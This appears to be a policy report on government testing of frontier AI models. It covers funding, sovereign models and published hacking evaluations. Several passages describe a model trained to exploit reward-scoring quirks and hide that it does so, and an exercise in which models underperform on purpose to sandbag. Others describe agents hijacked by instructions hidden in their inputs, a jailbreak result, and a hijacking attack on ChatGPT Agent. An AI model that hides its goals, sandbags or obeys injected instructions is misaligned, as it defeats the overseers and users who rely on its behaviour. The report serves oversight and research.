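Other regulators charge the companies they oversee. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data, and the EU's aviation safety agency charges manufacturers to certify aircraft. Few people would say that taxpayers should pay the whole cost of checking a profitable company's product.

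This is a good argument for fees but a weaker one for donations. A drug company owes the FDA the fee whether or not it liked the agency's last decision, while a donor can decide each year whether to give.

Fees can create pressure too. The FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews in return for fees from drug companies. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. Still, a government that charges developers for tests should be careful about promising them quick answers.

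### Ways to reduce the dependence

The simplest remedy is for testing institutes to pay for models that are already on sale. Model use in 20 tests like the 50-task example would cost about $250,000, including elicitation. That is about 0.3% of AISI's annual budget and 2% of CAISI's. If each test used ten times as many tokens, AISI could still easily afford the model use, but CAISI would have to spend nearly a quarter of its budget on it.

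CAISI therefore needs more money from Congress. FedScoop reports that H.R. 9363, the House bill that would establish it in law, provides $20 million a year. That is $6 million below IFP's estimate of the minimum. The administration's larger request would also have to cover work such as analysing Chinese models, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). Public money also brings political pressure, as CAISI found when officials told it to pause its reports.

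A statutory fee would raise money without depending on a donor's goodwill. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $20 billion in revenue would raise $20 million, as much as H.R. 9363 would give CAISI in a year. The government should collect the fee from every large developer and let the institute decide which models to test. Illinois has chosen a weaker design, because auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to please the developers they audit. From 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab.

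*Pooled funds* mix money from several donors so that no single company pays for a particular project. The EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Congress has already authorised such foundations for four other federal bodies, according to the *EPIC Act One Pager* from Senator Coons's office.

A foundation does not solve the problem if officials still ask the donors for money. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health cancelled a $100 million trial of moderate drinking after a review found that agency staff had sought funding for it from alcohol companies, which had pledged their contributions through the agency's foundation. A pool for AI testing would need several unrelated donors, multi-year commitments and a rule that donors cannot choose the projects.

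For unreleased models, a fixed entitlement would work better. The developer would agree in advance to supply a set number of tokens for each model and could not reduce that number after a critical report. At the rates in the 50-task example, 100 billion tokens would cost $138,800 at list prices, and providing them would cost the developer less. An agreement could include this now, though only a law could stop the developer from leaving it.

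Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, and public bodies could start immediately. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI trends, names the donor of every gift of $70,000 or more. Its *Support Us* page lists a $600,000 grant for computing from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026. AISI and CAISI could publish a similar list each year of the free tokens, cloud time and money they received from each company. This would help outsiders decide which results to check first, though it would not remove any bias.

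AISI should pay for models that are commercially available, negotiate a fixed entitlement to use unreleased ones, and disclose both arrangements. CAISI should do the same, but it will first need a larger budget or a statutory fee. University researchers will probably still need company donations, and NSF could make relying on them less risky by reserving a share of its own computing power for projects that no company wants to support.

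### Warning signs

These signs do not prove that a company has influenced a test, but each is a good reason to ask more questions:

- One company supplies more than a quarter of a testing body's computing or research money, and the body has no plan to replace it.
- The testers negotiate next year's credits while they are writing a report on the donor's model.
- The donor can end its support without notice or a public explanation.
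- The testers lower their token limit or drop a planned test because the credits ran out.
- The donor approves individual research topics or can read proposals to test its own models.
- A report leaves out comparisons between companies or removes criticism after the donor has read a draft, and does not explain why.
- The testing body will not say what it received for free.

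## Whether governments should train their own large models

Baroness Berger told the House of Lords in June 2026 that seven other countries, including France, Germany and Switzerland, were investing in their own AI models. The reasons she gave were data control, data protection and, above all, economic competitiveness (Hansard, 2026). Some countries also want a model that handles their own languages well. These may be good reasons, but they have little to do with oversight. A government that wants to oversee the AI industry has to ask whether training a large model would help its officials understand the models that companies build.

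Britain could train a large model on a supercomputer it already owns, but with only about a thirtieth of the computation used in the largest known training run.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Training takes about three times the 2 FLOP per active parameter that running a model needs for each token, because the computer also has to work out how each weight contributed to the error in the model's prediction:

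training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models for national use, uses this formula as one of two ways to estimate training computation under the EU AI Act. The formula gives about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters and 28 trillion training tokens.

The other method starts from the hardware. Suppose Britain gave all of Isambard-AI to one training run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The machine has about 5,400 GPUs, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If they ran at 40% of that speed, the total would be:

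5,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, used about the same amount of training compute. The total is also above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, so a public model of this size would fall under the AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models if anyone offered it on the EU market.

The 40% figure is a little optimistic. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Swiss public institutions trained Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on the same type of chip at 723 tokens per second per chip. By the formula above, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 30% of the peak. At that rate, Isambard-AI would reach about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

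Private developers are far ahead in computing power. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to match it. Training runs since Grok 4's release in July 2025 have probably been larger, because the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

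The United States has larger public machines. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, has 10,624 nodes with six GPUs each, according to *AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather and climate model that the laboratory trained on Aurora. The table compares the computation these machines could do in 90 days, at 40% of their peak speed, with the computation used to train existing models.

| Training run | FLOP | Share of Grok 4's total |
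|---|---|---|
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 4.6 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Apertus, estimated from its speed and GPU-hours | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3% |
| All of Isambard-AI for 90 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.4% |
| All of Aurora for 90 days | 9 × 10²⁵ | 18% |
| A machine 20 times as fast as Isambard-AI for 90 days | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 67% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

Even if Britain put all the public computing power it plans to have by 2030, after a twentyfold expansion, into a single machine, that machine could not match in 90 days what xAI did in 2025. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of its peak speed, it could do the Isambard-AI run in about eight hours.

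The British run would still be cheap by industry standards. Its 11.7 million GPU-hours would cost about £15 million at Isambard-AI's own rate or £42 million at Amazon's London price. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) reports that Lord Tarassenko, a senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords in June 2026 that the institute could lead a team to train a national model "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". These figures support his claim for the final run, although trial runs, data and staff would add a lot to the cost. That would not be enough to build a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

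The cheapest option is to continue training an existing model. Thomson-1.0-Large took about 88,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $480,000 at the median price for the newest chips.

Training computation is only a rough guide to ability. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might take only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. A public model could therefore do better than its place in the table suggests. But companies use the same techniques on their larger models, so this would not necessarily close the gap.

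### What engineers learn from a training run

Some knowledge comes only from doing the work, and the Swiss project is the best public record of it. The core of the project lasted about eight months in 2025, and the largest model took more than 6 million GPU-hours. Coles and colleagues report problems that no benchmark would have revealed:

- A bug in the Linux operating system kept crashing machines. Programmers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version approved for the supercomputer still had it.
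- A clash between programs on the same machine was very unlikely in a small job (about 0.6%) but had a 78% chance of happening on 256 nodes.
- Internet providers mistook the project's web crawling for a cyberattack.
- A storm interrupted the cooling system, which uses lake water.

An official who has trained a large model is harder to mislead. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, much of its evidence came from company records and interviews. An official with training experience knows which records a developer must have, and can judge whether a bad network connection plausibly explains a gap in them.

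Most of the Swiss lessons, though, were about storage, networks and software drivers. They would help a tester check a developer's claims about computing power, but not judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A government can also get this knowledge by hiring people who have worked for developers, as Britain did in 2023.

Apertus is probably more useful to testers for its openness. Its makers published the training code and full details of how they prepared the data, which most developers of open-weight models do not. If Apertus answers a dangerous question well, a tester can search its training data for the answer to find out whether the model memorised it or worked it out. The Dutch government began funding a model called GPT-NL in 2023, and its makers also put great weight on knowing where their data comes from and having the right to use it. But testers anywhere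 can use Apertus for this research, so governments don't each need to train their own model.

### Models trained on secret data

No company can train a model on a state's nuclear secrets, so the three American weapons laboratories have trained one themselves. Each holds data that it cannot easily share, even with the other two. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes how they built a prototype called Chandler through *federated learning*:

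1. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data.
2. At the end of each round, the laboratories exchange the updated weights but not the data.
3. Software averages the weights into a single model.
4. Each laboratory starts the next round from that model.

Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project, says commercial models often do badly on questions about the laboratories' work because they were never trained on the data. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the responsible office at NNSA, says the agency will need to keep training and retraining models on classified data.

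The laboratories built Chandler for their own work, but a model like it could also help with testing. On a classified network, it could check another model's answers about weapons, which cleared experts now have to read. Testers could also compare it with a commercial model to see how much difference the secret data makes.

However, a model's weights can carry traces of its training data, and the team is still working on ways to stop the model from memorising and repeating that data. Until they succeed, a government would have to guard the model as carefully as the secrets it was trained on, and civilian testers without clearances could not use it.

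This reason for a government to train its own model is the hardest to satisfy in another way. But it supports a specialised model on a closed network, perhaps one adapted from an existing open-weight model, rather than a national rival to ChatGPT.

### Independence from developers

The argument for independence grew stronger in June 2026, when British users lost access to Anthropic's newest models after an American export order. Hazell calls the episode "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". In October George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, said Britain needed its own AI to avoid depending on foreign systems that could be cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*).

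A British model would protect a hospital or ministry that had built its software on it, but it would do much less for oversight. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, testers needed to know what Mythos 5.1 could do, and they could not have learned that from a British model.

Testers also use language models as tools to search transcripts, play the part of users and simulate the internet. AISI has used one Claude model to help test others. An institute that relies on a developer's model to test that developer's other models could lose access to the tool as well as the model it wants to test, and it might miss a flaw the two share.

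An open-weight model can also do these jobs, without the risk of access being cut off. The Swiss project itself used one to label a large set of training examples. Its researchers tested several models against human judgments and chose one based on Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Why Britain's taskforce turned to testing

Britain considered a national model before it had a testing institute. In April 2023 the UK government promised in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* to build "sovereign" capabilities in large models for the benefit of public services. The money was for infrastructure and public procurement, and the first trials in public services were to start within six months. The announcement did not commit Britain to training a model, but some readers took it that way. Engadget's *The UK will spend £100 million to develop its own 'sovereign' AI* reported that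 the country aimed to rival models like ChatGPT.

By September the taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and was building a research team to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that when its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience. By the end of October it had 150 years, according to Hogarth (2023).

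This history is good evidence for the objection that a national model would take staff away from testing. A department with one specialist could not have trained a competitive model that year, but a small team could start testing other people's models within months. A national model would also need many of the researchers the taskforce struggled to recruit. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the taskforce said its hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because their pay had "ballooned" and the best-known companies offered more prestige and better chances to learn.

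Governments may still have something to learn from training models, despite the taskforce's change of aim. The taskforce justified the change by citing the risks of frontier models, and it still arranged computing power for fine-tuning and for studying models' internals. It gave priority to the kinds of training that help testers and do not require a national model first.

### The debate since 2023

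Viscount Camrose, then a minister in the department, told a parliamentary committee that the government saw the advantages of a national model "in principle" but wanted more evidence, according to a UK Parliament transcript. He said the decision would depend on whether a national model could do things that companies did not offer on good commercial terms. This is a sensible test for buying software, but it leaves out what officials might learn by building the model.

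In February 2024 a House of Lords committee said government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and that Britain risked depending on foreign companies for a critical technology, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Holyrood reports that the committee preferred commissioning a model from outside developers to having civil servants train one, because this would cost less and carry fewer risks. The government would set the ethical and safety standards, but the contractor's engineers would gain most of the experience.

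Soon after Lord Tarassenko joined the House of Lords in 2024, he called a plan for a custom-built public-sector model "pointless", according to The Stack's *House of Lords homegrown "sovereign" British LLM plan slammed as "pointless"*. By June 2026 he was asking what more evidence the government needed to fund a national model. The two proposals differed, and the American export order had just shown how quickly access to models could disappear. He declared a conflict of interest because he has a post at the Alan Turing Institute, which would lead the project.

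The British government has chosen to support private companies rather than train its own large model. Its Sovereign AI fund has invested in Cosine, a British company that plans to train a model called Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI. BT, HSBC and BAE are among its partners, according to *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026). When asked in the Lords why Britain was not building its own model, Baroness Lloyd said the fund concentrated on areas where the country could realistically gain an advantage.

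The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, also opposes a British ChatGPT. It wants a national laboratory for open-source AI that would build on existing strengths. Such a laboratory could help with oversight if it published tools for testing models, but the institute's main concern is economic growth and better public services.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

A government that wants to study a capable model can usually download a better one than it could train. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed ones. A government model trained with a thirtieth of Grok 4's computation would probably be much further behind.

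Lord Tarassenko said Britain should not rely on Chinese open-source models, "for obvious reasons". The objection is serious when a ministry wants to use such a model to run public services, since the developer could have planted a hidden flaw. It matters much less in a testing laboratory, where testers can keep the model on an isolated machine and would have good reason to study any hidden flaw.

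Testers can train a downloaded model further, but they cannot find out how it would have turned out if a million documents had been left out of its original training data. That experiment requires training a model from the start.

### Racing, and judging one's own model

Another objection is that public models would intensify competition between countries. Baroness Berger's question shows how this could happen, because she cited other countries' projects as a reason for Britain to consider its own. A training run the size of Apertus is too far behind the frontier to put much pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic. A government that tried to catch up would have to spend billions, and would then have the same reason as a company to cut testing short when a rival was about to release a model.

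A public model could also undermine the neutrality of the institute that tests it. The taskforce wanted a neutral body to evaluate frontier models so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". If AISI trained a national model and then tested it against company models, the same objection would apply to AISI. Its staff would know one model far better than the others, and a minister who had funded that model would not welcome a bad result. Developers might also be less willing to share trade secrets with an institute that could use them in its own product.

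Separating the two jobs reduces this problem. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, and none of them regulates AI companies. Britain has not fully separated the two jobs, since the department responsible for AISI also runs the fund that invested in Cosine. If AISI tests Lumen Sovereign, it should publish the result in the same form as for any other model and disclose the government's stake.

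### Small models with planted flaws

Testers can get much of the benefit of training without building a national model. They can train small models, or retrain existing ones, to have a flaw they chose, and then have other researchers try to find it. Because the testers know what the flaw is, they can measure how often a detection method works, which is impossible with a commercial model whose flaws nobody knows.

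In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic invented 52 quirks in the automatic scoring systems that developers use in training, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained a model to exploit such quirks and hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

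The result fits the argument that testers need deep access, but one failure by one team is weak evidence about API testing in general. The successful teams could also search the training data, which governments rarely get to see.

In AISI's exercise on sandbagging, one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Training the models on a single correct example was enough to restore the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Without models made to underperform, AISI might have trusted detection methods that do not work.

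Testers need many such models to measure a method's success rate precisely. If a method finds the flaw in 9 out of 10 models, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it finds the flaw in 90 out of 100, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%.

Training a model of the size that Tice and colleagues trained from scratch takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, so training 100 would take 2 million. That is a third of what training Apertus took, and would cost about £2.5 million on Isambard-AI. Adding flaws to copies of an existing model would be much cheaper. The researchers should include models without flaws, to count false alarms, and keep the people who plant the flaws apart from those who look for them.

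A method that works on a model with 7 billion parameters may fail on one with a trillion, and a flaw that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training. Testers should therefore repeat the most promising experiments on a large open-weight model, then ask developers to let them try the methods on closed models.

A larger public training run would be worth considering if the results changed with model size and no developer would allow the necessary experiment. Several governments could then share the cost of one run and have universities or a supercomputing centre carry it out. They should choose the experiment before the model size, and keep a complete record of the data and every stage of training.

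## Judging whether a government test was good enough

Readers can judge the result of a government test by asking six questions about how the testers worked and what happened afterwards.

| Question | A good answer | What a poor answer means |
|---|---|---|
| Did the testers have the model that the developer later released? | The report identifies the version, and the developer confirms that it released the same one | The released model may be more capable, or have weaker safeguards |
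| Did they have enough time? | About 20 business days, or less if they had already built the test | The model may have failed because of a rushed set-up |
| If they were measuring ability, were the safeguards off? | Yes, including any filters outside the model | Refusals may look like inability |
| Had scores stopped rising? | Yes, at a level below the maximum score | The score is only a minimum |
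| Could the testers publish? | Yes, and nobody else could edit their conclusions | Bad news may be missing |
| Did anything change as a result? | The developer lists what it fixed, and the testers check the fixes | The test may have had no practical effect |

Too little testing time, active safeguards and a low token limit usually make a model look less capable than it is. If testers find a dangerous ability anyway, the result is still valid, provided the model did not cheat. If they find none, these conditions could be the reason, so readers should be stricter with reassuring results than with alarming ones.

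The first question is easy to overlook because developers often use one name for several versions of a model. In 2024 US AISI said that it and the British institute had evaluated "a version of OpenAI's o1 model". That wording is accurate, but readers can't tell from it how close the tested version was to the one OpenAI sold. Versions of the same model can perform differently. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview did better than the first on The Last Ones and also broke into Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. No model had solved Cooling Tower before.

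### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. It published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that the models lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption.

The largest differences were in security. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model was 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working on. Agents hijacked this way sent phishing messages and ran malware in a simulation. When testers used a jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*.

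These results are useful to a company choosing a model for customer service. They matter less for judging what a determined attacker could do, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

CAISI had evaluated four more models by July 2026. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the month of its release. It then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in early July. Later that month it tested Kimi K3 together with the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had also compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in its own study. It chose these models because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

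| Model | Tester | How far behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | CAISI | Behind, but the best Chinese model at the time |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | About 8 months overall |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | About 6 months overall, 4 months in hacking |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 4 to 7 months in hacking |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | CAISI and AISI | "Significantly below" the best in hacking, with no figure in months |

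To get a gap in months, testers find an older closed model that did about as well as the newer one and compare their release dates. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the gap is four months.

CAISI combines results from many tasks with a method based on *item response theory*, which examiners also use to score school tests. It estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model gets more credit for solving a task that most others fail. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance.

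The gap depends on what the testers measure. CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers several kinds of ability, while AISI's range of four to seven months covers only hacking, so the two results do not contradict each other. Both institutes measure the gap to released models, which is shorter than the gap to developers' best internal models.

CAISI may be biased, because the administration it belongs to wants American AI to lead. But its estimate for GLM-5.2 in hacking is at the low end of AISI's range, so it did not exaggerate the American lead in that case. AISI also found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had been through most of 2025. Readers have good reason to believe two governments that reach similar answers about a model anyone can download and retest.

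### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had at most a week to test the model and did not have its weights. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

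One of these was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own program. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the 41 tasks. The best American models reached it on an average of 20. The last stage matters far more than the overall score when judging how much damage a model could do.

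In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. That one success shows that it can do the task, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. AISI had reported the first success by any model only in April.

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to make a fair comparison. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. UK AISI and CAISI also stated the main limits of the practice network, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

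The test therefore does well on safeguards and publication, and poorly on time. It is also unclear whether Kimi K3's scores were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, so its success in The Last Ones is more convincing than its failures on ExploitBench. A longer test with the weights might have shown that Kimi K3 could reach the last stage.

### Zero Energy

AISI depended on OpenAI's cooperation for its hardest hacking test. Zero Energy is a practice network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no route that its builders deliberately left open. AISI developed it as part of a series of harder networks, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

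UK AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, as reported in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time.

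GPT-5.6 Sol's failures make the other results more convincing. If AISI had accidentally left an easy way in, the older model would probably have found it at least once. The difference is also much too large to be luck. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 runs, two equally good models would score 12 to 0 less than once in a million comparisons.

AISI was right to leave the interrupted run out of the success rate if the fault was unrelated to the model. Counting it as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's rate only to 92%.

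In April, the best models usually failed to complete the easier network, The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Eight months later, two models completed a harder network on every attempt.

But because both new models got the maximum score, Zero Energy cannot show which is better, or how much more security it would take to stop them. When a model has solved everything in a test, its score is only a minimum estimate of its ability. AISI needs a harder network to find the limit, and it will have to keep building harder ones as models improve.

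AISI tested the models with their hacking safeguards disabled, so the results show what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past the safeguards. AISI expects to test other developers' models later. Until it does, the results do not show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than Anthropic's or Google's, since a developer that cooperates with a difficult test may be the first to get an alarming result.

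The results came too late to affect either model's release. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since early September, and customers could already use GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's two-month pause in its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident probably contributed to the delay.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the new executive order. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal linked the pause to growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue its tests internally. Some officials thought the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

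The halt was only partial at first, because CAISI still published its reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. The administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", specifically on censorship and Chinese government propaganda. On 13 August, a day after CAISI updated the Kimi K3 report, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Department about reports that publication had stopped, and pointed to that instruction (Khanna, 2026).

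By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It had also had no permanent director since the last one resigned. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

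The centre still publishes guidance, most recently in October with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The paper lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions, the last of which is to share information publicly. But the centre's most recent public evaluation of a model appears to be the Kimi K3 report.

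Even before June, the public saw little of CAISI's work on American models. In 2024 its predecessor published joint reports with AISI on o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's reports since then have covered Chinese models, using American ones mainly for comparison. Most of the 40-odd evaluations it had completed by May 2026 were therefore private.

### Weighing secrecy against outside checks

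A report can reveal attack methods, test questions or secrets about weapons. Criminals can learn from the score alone which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking, perhaps before anyone has strengthened its defences.

These arguments are weaker for open-weight models. An attacker can download GLM-5.2 and test it without CAISI's help, so keeping a report secret mainly withholds information from companies considering the model. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, noted in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models, and argued that published findings benefit other researchers.

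Secrecy also hides mistakes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, points out that the executive order does not explain how the agencies will get the staff and resources for the tests. An agency short of staff or resources could run a poor test, and nobody outside would know. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but without published results, outsiders would see the extra money and not any interference with the findings.

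ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers share their crash-test data with the public. The comparison only partly supports publishing AI test results, because those results, unlike crash-test data, could help someone cause harm.

AISI's Zero Energy report is a better example. It gives the success rates of two models that can break into a well-defended network, and AISI published it after working with the NCSC, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. It is too early to know whether the report helped any attackers, but Britain, which has much the same enemies as the United States, decided that the public should know the result.

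The government could also keep a score secret and still publish most of what readers need to judge the test: the model's version number, the length of the test, the state of the safeguards, the number of attempts and whether scores were still rising. These facts would give an attacker almost nothing, so the government could release them with every classified test. It would have to be much more open than it is now. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework even after agreeing to a settlement in a freedom of information lawsuit.

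### What developers fixed

The best-documented effect of government tests is that developers fix flaws in their products. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. CAISI combined the flaws with a hijacking attack and showed that an attacker could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

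CAISI found these flaws after the product's release, so customers were exposed to them for a short time. The case still shows the value of testers with different skills. OpenAI had its own security team, but CAISI's testers combined ordinary software flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents.

The evidence for changes before release is less detailed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He also called the government's technical abilities "impressive", but he had good reason to be polite. The quoted remarks do not identify any of the changes, which could have been repairs to dangerous flaws or small adjustments to the filters.

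A test can also affect people outside the company. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. Issuing a warning like this may be the most useful thing a government can do with a result that arrives after release, but the benefit is hard to measure because nobody counts the attacks that fail thanks to a warning.

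### Whether a test has ever stopped a release

GPT-5.6 is the closest known case. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, about two weeks after the request.

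Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a source who said the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". But OpenAI said at the time that it would not have chosen a staggered release.

The administration made its request before CAISI finished testing, and it cited general security concerns. The delay therefore shows that the government can hold up a launch while it tests a model, but not that a test result caused the delay. CAISI published nothing about GPT-5.6, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found a serious problem.

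The government went further with its June 2026 export order, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had raised the alarm after getting past Fable 5's safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026) reports that two weeks later the administration approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest hacking model. A private company's finding thus led to the strongest action any government has taken against a released American model, while there is no public case of a government's own test stopping a release.

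Government tests may still be useful, because a developer that learns of a serious flaw may fix it quietly and launch on time. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of CAISI's agreements. But when a model launches on time, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer fixed a flaw or ignored a warning.

Developers and testers could publish a short record of each test, listing how many serious flaws the testers reported, how many the developer fixed before launch, and why it left any unfixed. The testers should repeat their attacks on the repaired model with new wording, because a filter that blocks the original prompt may let a slightly different one through.
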